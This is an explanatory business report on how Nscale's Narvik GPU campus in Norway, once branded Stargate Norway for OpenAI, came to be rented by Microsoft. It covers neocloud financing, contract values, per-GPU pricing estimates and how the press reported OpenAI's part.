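# Microsoft's rental of AI computing at Nscale's Narvik campus, once planned for OpenAI's Stargate

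## Rented AI computing and the companies involved

Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out the chips inside them, is developing a 230-megawatt campus at Narvik in northern Norway. Nscale (2026) announced on April 14 that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional Nvidia Rubin GPUs there, for delivery in 2027. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing in training and running AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had presented the site in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, with itself as a possible first customer. It held talks with Nscale but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

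### How the rental business works

Companies that train or sell AI models need tens of thousands of GPUs, and many cannot build data centers fast enough to house them. Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, fill part of the gap. A typical project starts with someone who has land and an electricity connection. The neocloud builds or leases a data center on the site, buys the GPUs and keeps them running. A customer contracts for the computing capacity, usually for several years, and lenders finance the GPUs against that contract.

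The industry calls the customer's commitment "offtake", a term also used in energy and mining, and calls the customer an "offtaker". These contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) describes such contracts by their price, quantity, length and the buyer's credit, and puts length and credit first. A good hourly rate gives a lender little protection if the contract ends after six months or the buyer can't pay.

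Microsoft's first contract at Narvik, from September 2025, covered about 52,000 GPUs, according to Nscale (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale raises $1.1B round backed by Nvidia* (2025) reported a five-year term and a value of $6.2 billion. That works out to roughly $2.70 per GPU per hour over the full five years.

GPUs lose value too quickly for lenders to rely on them as security. Burch and Margulies note that lenders will finance a data center or a power plant over 15 years but heavily discount GPUs as collateral, and look to the signed offtake contract instead. Typically a separate company, a "special purpose vehicle", holds both the GPUs and the contract. If the neocloud defaults, the lenders take control of that company and collect the customer's payments themselves.

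The customer's credit then sets the price of the debt. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compare two borrowings by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. On its ordinary unsecured bonds CoreWeave pays about 10 percent. On a loan with a commitment from Meta behind it, CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent, less than one percentage point above Meta's own cost of borrowing. Since lenders typically put up 70 to 80 percent of the value of the GPUs, the difference matters a great deal: in the firm's model, moving from 5.62 to 10 percent interest cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent. (SemiAnalysis sells advice to GPU lenders and has an interest in the market's growth. The CoreWeave rates, though, do not depend on its model.)

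In the deals that Nishball and colleagues describe, lenders also ask for cash flow of at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due. A project that owes $100 million in a year would need a projected cash flow of at least $130 million.

A neocloud therefore struggles to build without a first customer. Many buyers will not commit until they see chips in a building, but the neocloud needs a loan to pay for both, and the lender wants to see a committed buyer. A Trump-branded data center project in Texas ran into this problem in April 2026. Axios reported in *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) that the project had no publicly confirmed anchor tenant and that the company's Toby Neugebauer acknowledged it could not move forward without one.

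A customer with weak credit can do similar damage. The investment firm Blue Owl struggled to find lenders for a $4 billion data center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, according to a Business Insider report cited in The Energy Mag's *Blue Owl Struggles to Line Up Debt* (2026). The tenant was CoreWeave, whose credit rating is below investment grade. CoreWeave borrows cheaply when Meta backs it, but lenders were put off because this loan depended on CoreWeave's own promise to pay.

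Nscale's borrowing follows the same pattern. In February 2026 it signed a $1.4 billion loan "backed by GPUs", with Blue Owl among the lead lenders. Nscale (2026) said the money would fund clusters with signed customer contracts, with some extra for clusters still in the pipeline. Although the chips are the named collateral, much of the lenders' assurance of repayment comes from those contracts.

Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue, typically for six years, in return for a share of what they earn above it. This partly gets around the lending problem, because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit while the neocloud rents to smaller customers on shorter terms. Nishball and colleagues present the guarantees as a response to a market in which lending "drops off almost entirely" outside five-year contracts backed by the largest technology companies, including hyperscalers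 (the biggest cloud operators, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon).

A contract with a creditworthy customer still leaves a neocloud at risk, because it eventually expires. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) points to neoclouds that sign 15-year building leases while their own customers commit for three years at most. It also reports a concern that hyperscalers use neoclouds only until their own data centers are ready. Margins are also modest. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* cites reports of 14 to 16 percent gross profit on GPU rental after labor, power and depreciation. According to McKinsey, neoclouds value the big contracts less for the profit than for steady use of their chips and credibility with investors, while hyperscalers pay extra for capacity that is ready to use.

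### Buildings, GPUs and cloud services

"Renting data center capacity" can mean several quite different purchases, and the news about Narvik has often blurred them.

In colocation, a company leases space in a building with power and cooling and brings its own machines. It can instead rent GPUs that someone else has bought, installed and connected. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a merger filing to the Norwegian competition authority, calls this GPU-as-a-service. Large customers often rent the machines without added software ("bare metal") and install their own. A company can also buy computing from a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure without dealing with the owner of the chips.

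A single site can involve several companies. In Texas, Nscale leases a site from Ionic Digital, fills it with its own GPUs and rents those to Microsoft, which sells computing to its own customers through Azure. According to measuredai's *Neoclouds*, Nvidia guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million, and Microsoft may take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent.

Narvik is simpler, because Nscale has no outside landlord of that kind. It first planned to own the campus jointly with the Norwegian investor Aker, through ventures called Aker Narvik DC and Aker Narvik GPU. Judging by their names, these seem to have been meant to hold the building and the chips separately. Nscale now manages the project alone. Microsoft rents GPUs from it, so Bloomberg's headline about Microsoft "taking over" the data center does not mean that Microsoft bought the campus. OpenAI told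 the news site ITPro that it would work with Microsoft to get computing in Norway (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026), which would make it a customer of Microsoft rather than a direct customer of Nscale.

### Megawatts and GPU counts

Developers describe data centers in megawatts (MW), the electricity a site can draw at once, because power is often the hardest thing to get and limits everything else. Customers care more about the number and type of GPUs they will have, which is only loosely related to a site's power. In the table, the figures for Texas and Loughton come from Nscale, those for Portugal and Iceland from Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*, and those for the original Narvik plan from OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*.

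| Site | Planned GPUs | Power | GPUs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, US | 104,000 | about 240 MW | 433 |
| Loughton, England | 23,000 | 50 MW | 460 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | about 20 MW | 630 |
| Keflavik, Iceland | 4,600 | 15 MW | 307 |
| Narvik, 2025 plan | 100,000 | 230 MW | 435 |

Sines has twice as many GPUs per megawatt as Keflavik. Much of the difference probably comes from what each power figure includes. One developer may report how much power the computers are expected to draw, while another reports the limit for the whole site, including cooling and room to grow. A megawatt figure may also describe an electricity supply that no chips use yet.

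GPU counts are hard to compare across generations. Microsoft's first Narvik contract is for GB300 systems, which use the generation Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra. The April 2026 agreement is for its successor, Vera Rubin. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia sells Vera Rubin in cabinet-sized units with 72 Rubin GPUs each, so 30,000 GPUs fill a little over 400 cabinets. A Rubin GPU does considerably more computing than a GB300 one, so the combined count of 82,000 GPUs (52,000 older and 30,000 newer) is accurate but nearly useless as a measure of computing. The megawatt figure is also a limited measure, because the same 230 MW supports more computing with each new generation.

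Comparing a site's power capacity with its GPU count can help catch mistakes. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE described the Narvik site as a 520 MW facility with 10,000 GPUs. That would be 52 kilowatts per GPU, over 20 times the ratio at Nscale's other large sites. OpenAI had planned 100,000 GPUs in a first phase of 230 MW, with a later 290 MW bringing the total to 520 MW.

### The companies

Nscale came out of cryptocurrency mining. Its founder, Josh Payne, also ran Arkon Energy, an Australian company. Data Center Dynamics reported that Arkon started in 2021 with a 5 MW facility in Brisbane and bought a hydroelectric-powered data center in Norway the following year. Bitcoin miners and AI companies both want plenty of cheap electricity and buildings that can cope with the heat, and Nscale was Arkon's move from mining to AI. It launched in 2024 at Arkon's site in Glomfjord, in northern Norway,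 initially offering mainly chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, reports that a reorganization in May 2026 reversed the corporate structure by placing Arkon under a new Nscale parent company.

Aker is a much older company, which dates its founding to 1841 and describes itself as an industrial investment company (Aker 2025). The Norwegian businessman Kjell Inge Røkke controls it, and its largest holding is the oil producer Aker BP. Aker had no data center business of its own when it teamed up with Nscale in 2025, but through a subsidiary it held several possible data center sites in northern Norway, including Kvandal, outside Narvik, where the campus stands. In March 2026 it exchanged its half of the joint venture for Nscale shares and invested another $350 million, which Aker (2026) expected to make it Nscale's largest shareholder, with 27.3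 percent of the share capital.

Microsoft is a hyperscaler with the kind of credit that lenders look for, and a very large customer of Nscale in Norway and elsewhere. In October 2025 the two companies announced contracts for about 200,000 GB300 GPUs in four countries, including 52,000 at Narvik, roughly a quarter of the total. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and has long supplied it with computing.

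Stargate is OpenAI's program of large data centers, on which it announced in January 2025 that it intended to spend $500 billion. OpenAI does not necessarily own or build the sites. At Narvik, Nscale was to design and build the campus and own it equally with Aker. Norway joined the program through OpenAI for Countries, under which OpenAI works with governments and local companies on AI infrastructure and on wider use of AI. This appeals to governments partly because it offers "sovereign" computing, which is capacity on their own territory that domestic companies and researchers can use. The first such data center project was Stargate UAE, and Norway was to have the first in Europe.

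### Announced, contracted, under construction, operating

A data center can make headlines years before it computes anything, and it helps to ask of every figure which stage it belongs to.

Capacity is "announced" when a company has made its plan public. A letter of intent from a customer does not change that status, because it ordinarily obliges nobody to buy. Capacity is "contracted" once a customer has signed a binding agreement to pay for it. "Under construction" means that crews are working on the site or in the building, and "operating" means that the GPUs are running and the customer can use them. These stages do not always come in order. A developer may break ground before it has a customer for the whole site, or sell capacity in a building that does not yet exist.

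OpenAI's part in Narvik never went beyond the announced stage. In July 2025, OpenAI said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". By September, SiliconANGLE had reported that Nscale had "inked a deal" to build the data center for OpenAI. In its first-quarter results the following May, Aker (2026) listed the new Microsoft contract as a replacement for a letter of intent with OpenAI.

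A company can have far more computing under contract than in operation. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale had $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts in November 2026, of which only about $6.4 billion was active.

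## From Stargate Norway to Microsoft's first contract, July 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced Stargate Norway on July 31, 2025. They planned a 230 MW campus at Kvandal, outside Narvik, hoped to add 290 MW later, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI published a short description of the plan. Nscale (2025) published a longer joint announcement that also covers costs. A stock exchange notice from Aker, available on FinancialReports, includes the same passage on costs.

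### The July 2025 announcement

Nscale and Aker had committed to very little of this. The 230 MW was a plan, the further 290 MW an ambition and the 100,000 GPUs a target. The two companies committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW. They were to provide at least $250 million of that as equity, split equally, and presumably meant to borrow most of the rest.

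A billion dollars for 20 MW is $50 million per megawatt. A building with power and cooling costs far less than that, so the sum almost certainly included GPUs. At the density planned for the whole campus, 20 MW would hold about 8,700 of them. Building all 230 MW at the same cost per megawatt would take $11.5 billion, and nobody had pledged close to that much. The partners had enough money to start but needed customers before they could finance the rest. They wrote that Kvandal could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured".

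Only one sentence of the announcement covers OpenAI's part in the project. In it, OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" and mentions an option to take more over time. OpenAI did not commit to buying anything, and it gave no quantity, price, contract length or starting date. The announcement lists no construction money from OpenAI, and Nscale and Aker were to be the only owners of the joint venture that would own the campus.

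The joint announcement refers to Aker and Nscale "as OpenAI customers", who would get local access to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't describe OpenAI as their customer.

Aker and Nscale also promised Norwegian startups and researchers priority access to the computing, and said surplus capacity would go to public and private users in the UK, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. They didn't say how many GPUs either group could expect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had wanted to bring Stargate to Europe "if the conditions are right" and thought it had found them in Narvik, citing its clean, affordable energy and suitable climate.

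At the end of July 2025, the campus had a site, two owners and funding for a small first phase. OpenAI, its best-known prospective customer, had let the project use the Stargate name but had not agreed to buy anything.

### Microsoft signs

Microsoft signed seven weeks later. On September 17, Aker (2025) reported a "binding five-year customer agreement" worth about $6.2 billion, under which Microsoft would receive computing capacity at Narvik in stages from 2026. Aker published the news as inside information under the EU's market abuse rules, which cover facts likely to move a company's share price. Calling a tentative deal "binding" in such a notice would risk action by the regulator, so the wording is more trustworthy than it would be in an ordinary press release.

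The headline credited the agreement to the "Aker-Nscale JV", which did not formally exist yet. Aker named Nscale, Microsoft and itself as the signatories. Aker and Nscale completed the joint venture on October 13, when Aker (2025) announced that the new company, Aker Nscale, would have its head office at Fornebu, near Oslo, and operational teams in Narvik.

Aker expected the cash flow from Microsoft to help pay for construction. Five years is also the most common length for very large GPU rentals, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A neocloud can borrow for the same five years, which removes most of the risk that rents will fall before it repays the debt. The neocloud usually locks in an annual return in the teens.

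Microsoft's freedom to leave the contract is harder to judge. Aker wrote only that it had "standard commercial terms and safeguards", which doesn't show whether Microsoft could leave if the chips arrived late. Delays did matter at Nscale's first British data center, where Microsoft withdrew as main customer in October 2026 after several postponements (Røise, 2026, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*).

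Nscale disclosed the number of GPUs at Narvik on October 15, 2025, listing about 52,000 there as part of its four-country deal with Microsoft for about 200,000. The figures for the individual sites add up to only 191,600. They include projects at Narvik and at Loughton, England, that the companies had already announced in September. The new projects, in Texas and Portugal, account for 116,600 GPUs.

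Delivery dates differed by site. Nscale was to start in Portugal in the first quarter of 2026, in Texas in the third quarter and at Loughton in early 2027. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) took the dates for Portugal and Texas as the start of building work. The difference is considerable, because a neocloud that breaks ground in the third quarter of 2026 can't also be delivering a service from the same building. (Plans for growth at these sites were less firm still. Microsoft declined an option to more than double one Nscale contract in November 2026, according to Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*.)

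On paper, Microsoft's contract left room for OpenAI at Narvik. If its 52,000 GPUs counted toward the 100,000 announced in July, about 48,000 remained for OpenAI or other customers. At the planned density, Microsoft's GPUs would need about 120 of the 230 MW.

The companies continued to advertise both names. On September 25, Nscale (2025) described the joint venture as including "Stargate Norway and a multi-billion-dollar agreement with Microsoft". Aker (2025) went further the same day, writing that "OpenAI and Microsoft have been announced as the JV's first customers". This was accurate for Microsoft, which had signed the week before. OpenAI had expressed an interest in becoming a customer, but the companies announced no purchase by OpenAI between July and September.

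Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) also described the July plan as a data center "with OpenAI as an anchor customer", but only Microsoft had signed the kind of contract at Narvik that lenders look for. Aker's announcement of October 13 more carefully distinguished Microsoft's agreement from OpenAI's project, describing the venture as "anchored by" the "off-take agreement with Microsoft, alongside the Stargate Norway project with OpenAI".

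Kristian Røkke, the new chief executive of Aker Nscale, thanked local people for helping to create "a real, operational foundation" for AI computing, although Microsoft's first GPUs at Narvik were not due until 2026.

It was also unclear who would use the GPUs. Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development and ventures, spoke of serving the company's cloud customers in Norway and across Europe. SemiAnalysis notes that a hyperscaler will often rent computing from a neocloud and resell it to an AI developer, keeping some of the revenue. None of the 2025 announcements described the Narvik contract this way, but nothing in them ruled out Microsoft reselling the capacity to OpenAI or others.

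### The price per GPU

The contract's price of roughly $2.70 per GPU-hour comes from combining the value that Aker published with Nscale's GPU count:

$6.2 billion ÷ (52,000 GPUs × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.72 per GPU-hour

The calculation assumes that the two figures describe the same hardware. They come from announcements four weeks apart, and if Microsoft added GPUs in between, the $6.2 billion bought fewer than 52,000 and the real price was higher. The calculation also assumes that every GPU is available for the full five years. Since Nscale was to deliver in stages, that holds only if each batch has its own five-year term. If the contract instead ends five years after the first delivery, and GPUs are available for four and a half years on average, the price rises to $3.02.

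The October deal provides a rough check on the result. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC and the Financial Times, put its value at up to $24 billion. That is $120,000 for each of the 200,000 GPUs, close to the $119,000 per GPU in the Narvik contract. Either Microsoft agreed to much the same price at every site, or someone calculated the $24 billion by scaling up the Narvik figure.

A market price to compare it with is harder to find. The best match would be a five-year price for GB300s, which SemiAnalysis tracks but shares only with paying subscribers. Its free index covers one-year contracts for the H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. Tunguz (2026), a post on an investor's blog, gives Ornn Compute Price Index figures for the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the one in the GB300. These are spot prices, which renters pay without a long commitment.

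| Rental | Chip | Date of price | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft at Narvik, five years | GB300 | September 2025 | $2.72 (calculated) |
| SemiAnalysis index, one year | H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| SemiAnalysis index, one year | H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| Ornn index in Tunguz, spot | B200 | early March 2026 | $2.31 |
| Ornn index in Tunguz, spot | B200 | late April 2026 | $4.95 |

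By the fall of 2025, Microsoft had agreed to pay 60 percent more per hour than companies were paying to rent H100s for a year. The price looks unremarkable because Microsoft was getting a newer and much faster chip. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the market still expected GPU rents to fall steeply as better chips arrived. If they were right, five years at a fixed price would have been a good deal for Nscale.

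Rents went up instead. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and video generation, and to a jump in memory chip prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon projects. The firm also arranges GPU rentals and uses some of those deals to check its index. By late April 2026, renting a B200 on the spot market cost about 80 percent more than Microsoft's rate for a better chip. Spot prices swing much more than five-year ones, so this gap doesn't show what a new contract at Narvik would have fetched. Unless the contract lets Nscale adjust the price, Microsoft had fixed its costs before the shortage, and Nscale would gain nothing from higher rents on those 52,000 GPUs.

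SemiAnalysis found that by March 2026 GPU owners could choose among customers and ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments. OpenAI had not signed a contract for its half of the Narvik plan or fixed a price for anything there, so the GPU shortage made that half more valuable to Nscale and probably more expensive for OpenAI.

Nscale's profit from the Microsoft contract is less certain. The July budget of $1 billion for 20 MW comes to roughly $115,000 per GPU, against $119,000 in revenue per GPU over five years. That would leave almost nothing for electricity, staff and interest. Presumably the first phase included work that later phases would share, and the buildings would outlast Microsoft's contract. Even so, the later phases had to cost much less per GPU for the contract to cover its costs.

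### Aker's land and shares

Aker was to put its northern sites into the joint venture. They belonged to nine companies under Aker Horizons, a subsidiary that had started in 2020 as an investor in green energy and industry, according to Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale.

Aker also invested in Nscale itself, committing $285 million to its $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025. The commitment was partly cash and partly land from Aker's Narvik holdings that Nscale would pass on to the joint venture. Aker did not publish the split. In return it received 9.3 percent of Nscale, counting shares that options and similar rights may create later. That implies a value of about $3.1 billion for the whole company. Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, joined Nscale's board.

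Aker had two further ways to increase its holding. An earn-out, an extra payment in shares, could take it to 12.2 percent. Aker could also convert its half of the joint venture into Nscale shares if Nscale listed on a stock exchange. This would exchange its direct claim on half of Narvik's earnings for a larger share of a company that was planning data centers in several countries.

The exchange came sooner than that. On March 9, 2026, as part of a new funding round of about $2 billion, the two companies agreed to fold the joint venture into Nscale. Aker received shares in return for its half of the venture and $350 million in cash, plus the full earn-out. Its stake in Nscale rose from 9.3 to about 23.9 percent, fully diluted. Aker (2026) announced on March 27 that it had completed all three steps.

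The round valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, nearly five times the September figure. At that valuation, $350 million buys about 2.4 percent of the company. Even after adding the 9.3 percent that Aker held before the round diluted it, more than 12 percentage points of Aker's stake remain unexplained. Going by the September terms, the earn-out accounts for perhaps three of these. Aker must therefore have received at least nine percent of Nscale, worth about $1.3 billion, for its half of the Narvik joint venture.

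In July 2025, each partner had expected to put about $125 million of equity into the first phase. The venture had since gained Microsoft's contract and more of Aker's land, but the $1.3 billion also depends on investors' high hopes for Nscale's business elsewhere, because Aker received it in Nscale shares. Aker could not yet sell those shares on any exchange.

Nscale (2026) said the change would put "delivery and governance under one entity" and that all existing projects would continue. Aker said the new structure was simpler and gave it more direct exposure to Nscale's growth. Kristian Røkke stepped down as head of the joint venture and became an adviser to Nscale.

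These reasons are believable, since a half-owned company would have needed Aker's agreement on large decisions at Narvik, while Nscale was doing much of the work and dealing with the same customer at other sites. A stock market listing probably mattered too, although neither company gave it as a reason. SiliconANGLE had reported in October that Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, was planning one, possibly for the second half of 2026. Under the old terms, Aker could have converted its half of Narvik into Nscale shares when Nscale listed, and new investors would have had to work out what that half was worth and how many shares Aker would receive. Settling the matter in March avoided this and let Nscale go to investors with the whole Microsoft contract.

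The exchange spread Aker's investment across all of Nscale's business. Before March, Aker had a claim on about 55 percent of any profit from Narvik, through its own half and its 9.3 percent share of Nscale's half. Afterward, its Nscale shares gave it a claim on about 24 percent of any profit from Narvik and from everything else Nscale did. Aker would now lose more from a setback in Texas or England and earn less from a success at Narvik.

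Nscale's promises to the region also changed slightly. In March it said its pledges to reuse waste heat, develop local skills and invest in regional infrastructure were "unchanged". It did not list the priority access that Norwegian startups and researchers were to have under the July 2025 plan.

### Contracts and plans in March 2026

Nscale (2026) said on March 16, a week after announcing the end of the joint venture, that it would bring more than 100,000 GPUs to Europe in 2027 as one of the first providers of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. These would support Microsoft at sites in "the UK, Norway and beyond". The announcement did not include OpenAI, and it showed that Nscale intended the next generation of chips at Narvik for Microsoft. Nscale did not divide the total among the sites, so the plan did not yet commit Microsoft to any particular number of Rubin GPUs there.

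That same day Nscale announced a far larger project in West Virginia, where Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for about 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, more than eight times the number in the Narvik contract. In Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), Eriksen welcomed the deal and called Microsoft "already a key customer in Narvik". The Narvik contract was still worth more to a lender than the letter of intent, because Microsoft had agreed to pay for the 52,000 GPUs there.

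Computer Weekly's report on the March funding round still listed Narvik as the "so-called Stargate Norway project" with OpenAI and Aker, though Aker was then giving up its direct ownership. OpenAI had only a letter of intent, while Microsoft had a contract. Nearly half of the 100,000 GPUs that the partners had planned for Narvik in July 2025 still had no announced buyer.

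## The April 2026 agreement

Within a month, Microsoft had agreed to rent most of the unsold half of Narvik. On April 14, 2026, Nscale announced that it had expanded its agreement with Microsoft and would add more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs to the campus, for delivery in 2027. The announcement does not mention OpenAI. Bloomberg and CNBC reported OpenAI's part, and many other sites repeated their reports.

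### What Nscale announced

Nscale presented the new order as an expansion of Microsoft's $6.2 billion contract from September 2025, but didn't say whether the companies had amended that contract or signed a separate one. If they amended it, Microsoft might be able to use a delay in the Rubin GPUs to renegotiate the terms for the older GPUs too.

The 30,000 GPUs are probably part of the 100,000 or more that Nscale had promised Europe in March, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

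After absorbing its joint venture with Aker, Nscale described Narvik as "a project solely managed by Nscale". Less than three months later, it set up a jointly owned company with Nordkraft, a power company based in Narvik, to manage the data center facilities there (Nscale, 2026). Nscale therefore seems to have meant that Aker no longer shared control of the project, not that only Nscale's staff would run the buildings.

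Nscale did not publish the contract's price, its length or the conditions under which Microsoft could leave it. It also did not say when in 2027 delivery would start, or how much of the 230 MW the new GPUs would use. Aker, a listed company, had disclosed the price and length of the 2025 contract. Nscale was still private in April 2026 and had less reason to disclose such terms.

Later documents fill few of these gaps. When Nscale (2026) announced a $790 million loan for Narvik on May 11, it referred to a "recently signed agreement", apparently this one, but gave no price. Company-wide figures from Nscale's share filings do allow a rough estimate. Rijo reports that Nscale's contracts with Microsoft and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were worth up to $88.4 billion together, of which Anthropic's made up as much as $44.6 billion. Press reports had valued Microsoft's 2025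 orders at up to $24 billion. The remainder should be what Microsoft ordered in 2026:

$88.4 billion − $44.6 billion − $24 billion = $19.8 billion

Microsoft's known orders from that period are the 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Narvik and 66,000 at Sines in Portugal, which Nscale (2026) announced on May 5. Dividing $19.8 billion evenly among these 96,000 GPUs gives about $206,000 each, or $6.2 billion for Narvik.

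The growth in Nscale's total contract value leads to a similar estimate. According to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), Nscale had $38 billion of active and signed contracts at the end of 2025. By the end of August 2026 it had $103.4 billion. Without Anthropic, the increase is $20.8 billion, which includes any new contracts with other customers. Dividing that increase over the same 96,000 GPUs would put Narvik's share at about $6.5 billion.

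So the April agreement was probably worth about as much as the first contract, for 22,000 fewer GPUs. If it also lasts five years, Microsoft is paying around $4.70 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.72 for the GB300s. This estimate is loose because Microsoft may have agreed to different prices in Norway and Portugal or changed some of its older orders, and the $24 billion is a press figure. The totals also don't show how long the contract lasts.

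### What reporters and OpenAI added

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale about capacity at Narvik but "didn't conclude an agreement". An unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted to lease roughly half of the campus, according to Quartz's summary of the CNBC story. w.media reported in *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) that OpenAI would not tell CNBC how much capacity it had discussed.

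Aker later supported the main part of this account on the record. Its first-quarter results mentioned a letter of intent with OpenAI, so OpenAI and Nscale had probably not signed a binding contract.

The claim about half of the campus has weaker support because it comes from a single person, but it is plausible. Microsoft's first contract already needed about half of the 230 MW, so a customer that wanted all the remaining capacity at Narvik would have been asking for the other half.

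OpenAI disputed that it was leaving. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," a spokesperson told CNBC and ITPro, adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway". The spokesperson also told CNBC that this would make better use of money OpenAI had already committed to Microsoft's Azure cloud under a $250 billion contract.

OpenAI's reply to Bloomberg was less definite. Knobloch reports in *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* that OpenAI said it was still examining an agreement on capacity in Norway. The two replies are compatible if OpenAI had decided to go through Microsoft but had not yet settled how much capacity to take.

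Here is who stands behind each of the main claims:

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Narvik | Nscale, with a supporting quotation from Microsoft | Yes |
| OpenAI and Nscale held talks but reached no agreement | People familiar with the talks, to Bloomberg | No |
| OpenAI wanted about half of the campus | One source, to CNBC | No |
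| OpenAI will get computing in Norway through Microsoft | An OpenAI spokesperson, to CNBC and ITPro | Yes |
| Microsoft's contract replaced a letter of intent with OpenAI | Aker, in its results for the first quarter of 2026 | Yes |

News sites disagreed about how firm OpenAI's new arrangement was. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) reported that OpenAI "will now lease the capacity through Microsoft". According to w.media, the two companies were still in talks. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI pulls out of Norway deal with Microsoft as substitute* said only that OpenAI might rent some of the capacity at some point.

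The cautious versions are closer to what OpenAI had said. OpenAI gave no number of GPUs or starting date, and it spoke of computing "in Norway" without promising to use the Narvik campus. Jon Tinter of Microsoft said the expansion would help "Microsoft customers" across Europe, a group that includes OpenAI and every other company that uses Azure. OpenAI's use of Narvik was therefore still only an announced plan in April 2026, as it had been in July 2025, except that OpenAI now expected to buy from Microsoft instead of Nscale.

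For the new deal, Nscale called the site the "Nscale Narvik campus" instead of Stargate Norway. ITPro concluded that the companies seemed to have dropped the Stargate branding.

### "Took over", "pulled out" and "leased"

Most short summaries of the deal use one of these three expressions, and all of them are partly wrong.

Bloomberg's headline had Microsoft taking over the data center from OpenAI. But Microsoft was already the only customer with a contract there, for 52,000 GPUs, and OpenAI had no capacity for it to take over. Bloomberg mentioned Microsoft's earlier $6.2 billion commitment in the second paragraph of the story, which many of the shorter rewrites left out. It would be fair to say that Microsoft took capacity that OpenAI had been negotiating for. BeBeez's *Microsoft contracts 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs from Nscale* (2026), a reprint of a Data Center Dynamics report, comes close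 to this, writing that Microsoft would "snap up the capacity" after OpenAI had "seemingly dropped out". (It also describes the site as belonging to the Aker Nscale joint venture, which Nscale had absorbed the month before.)

OpenAI neither owned nor rented the Narvik data center, so it had nothing to hand off. Keegan's *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft* (2026) is therefore wrong on that point, and "pulled out" is misleading because it suggests that OpenAI had a contract to leave. The misunderstanding goes back to the original announcement, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) opened by reporting that OpenAI "has agreed to be an anchor customer". OpenAI had committed to nothing that day. Readers who remembered that report would naturally have taken the April 2026 news for a cancellation.

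A week earlier, OpenAI had publicly paused Stargate UK, another project with Nscale, which also encouraged the belief that it had paused the Norwegian project. Knobloch wrote that OpenAI was "also pausing" that project, although OpenAI had announced no pause in Norway and said it was going ahead.

Still, "pulled out" is partly justified, because OpenAI had put its brand on the site and signed at least a letter of intent, and by April it no longer planned to rent from Nscale. Techzine accurately wrote that OpenAI was abandoning its plans to buy capacity "directly from Nscale's data center". It is unclear who ended the talks. Bloomberg's sources said only that the two sides had not concluded an agreement, which would also be true if Nscale had chosen Microsoft over OpenAI.

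In September 2026, the Norwegian article *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still mistakenly described OpenAI as a customer at the site.

Keegan wrote that Nscale would now rent the data center site to Microsoft. Bloomberg's opening sentence, about renting "data center capacity", can be read the same way, but its next sentence makes clear that Microsoft is renting chips. Nscale therefore bears the cost of buying 30,000 Rubin GPUs.

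### How much of the campus Microsoft has rented

Microsoft has ordered 52,000 GB300s and 30,000 Rubin GPUs for Narvik, a total of 82,000 on a campus that was to hold 100,000. A Rubin GPU needs considerably more electricity than a GB300, so fewer of them fit into 230 MW. The lower total therefore does not necessarily mean that almost a fifth of the campus is still unsold.

(According to ITPro, the original plan was for 100,000 Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI had mentioned only "100,000 NVIDIA GPUs", and a density of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU suggests that the planners had the GB300 generation in mind.)

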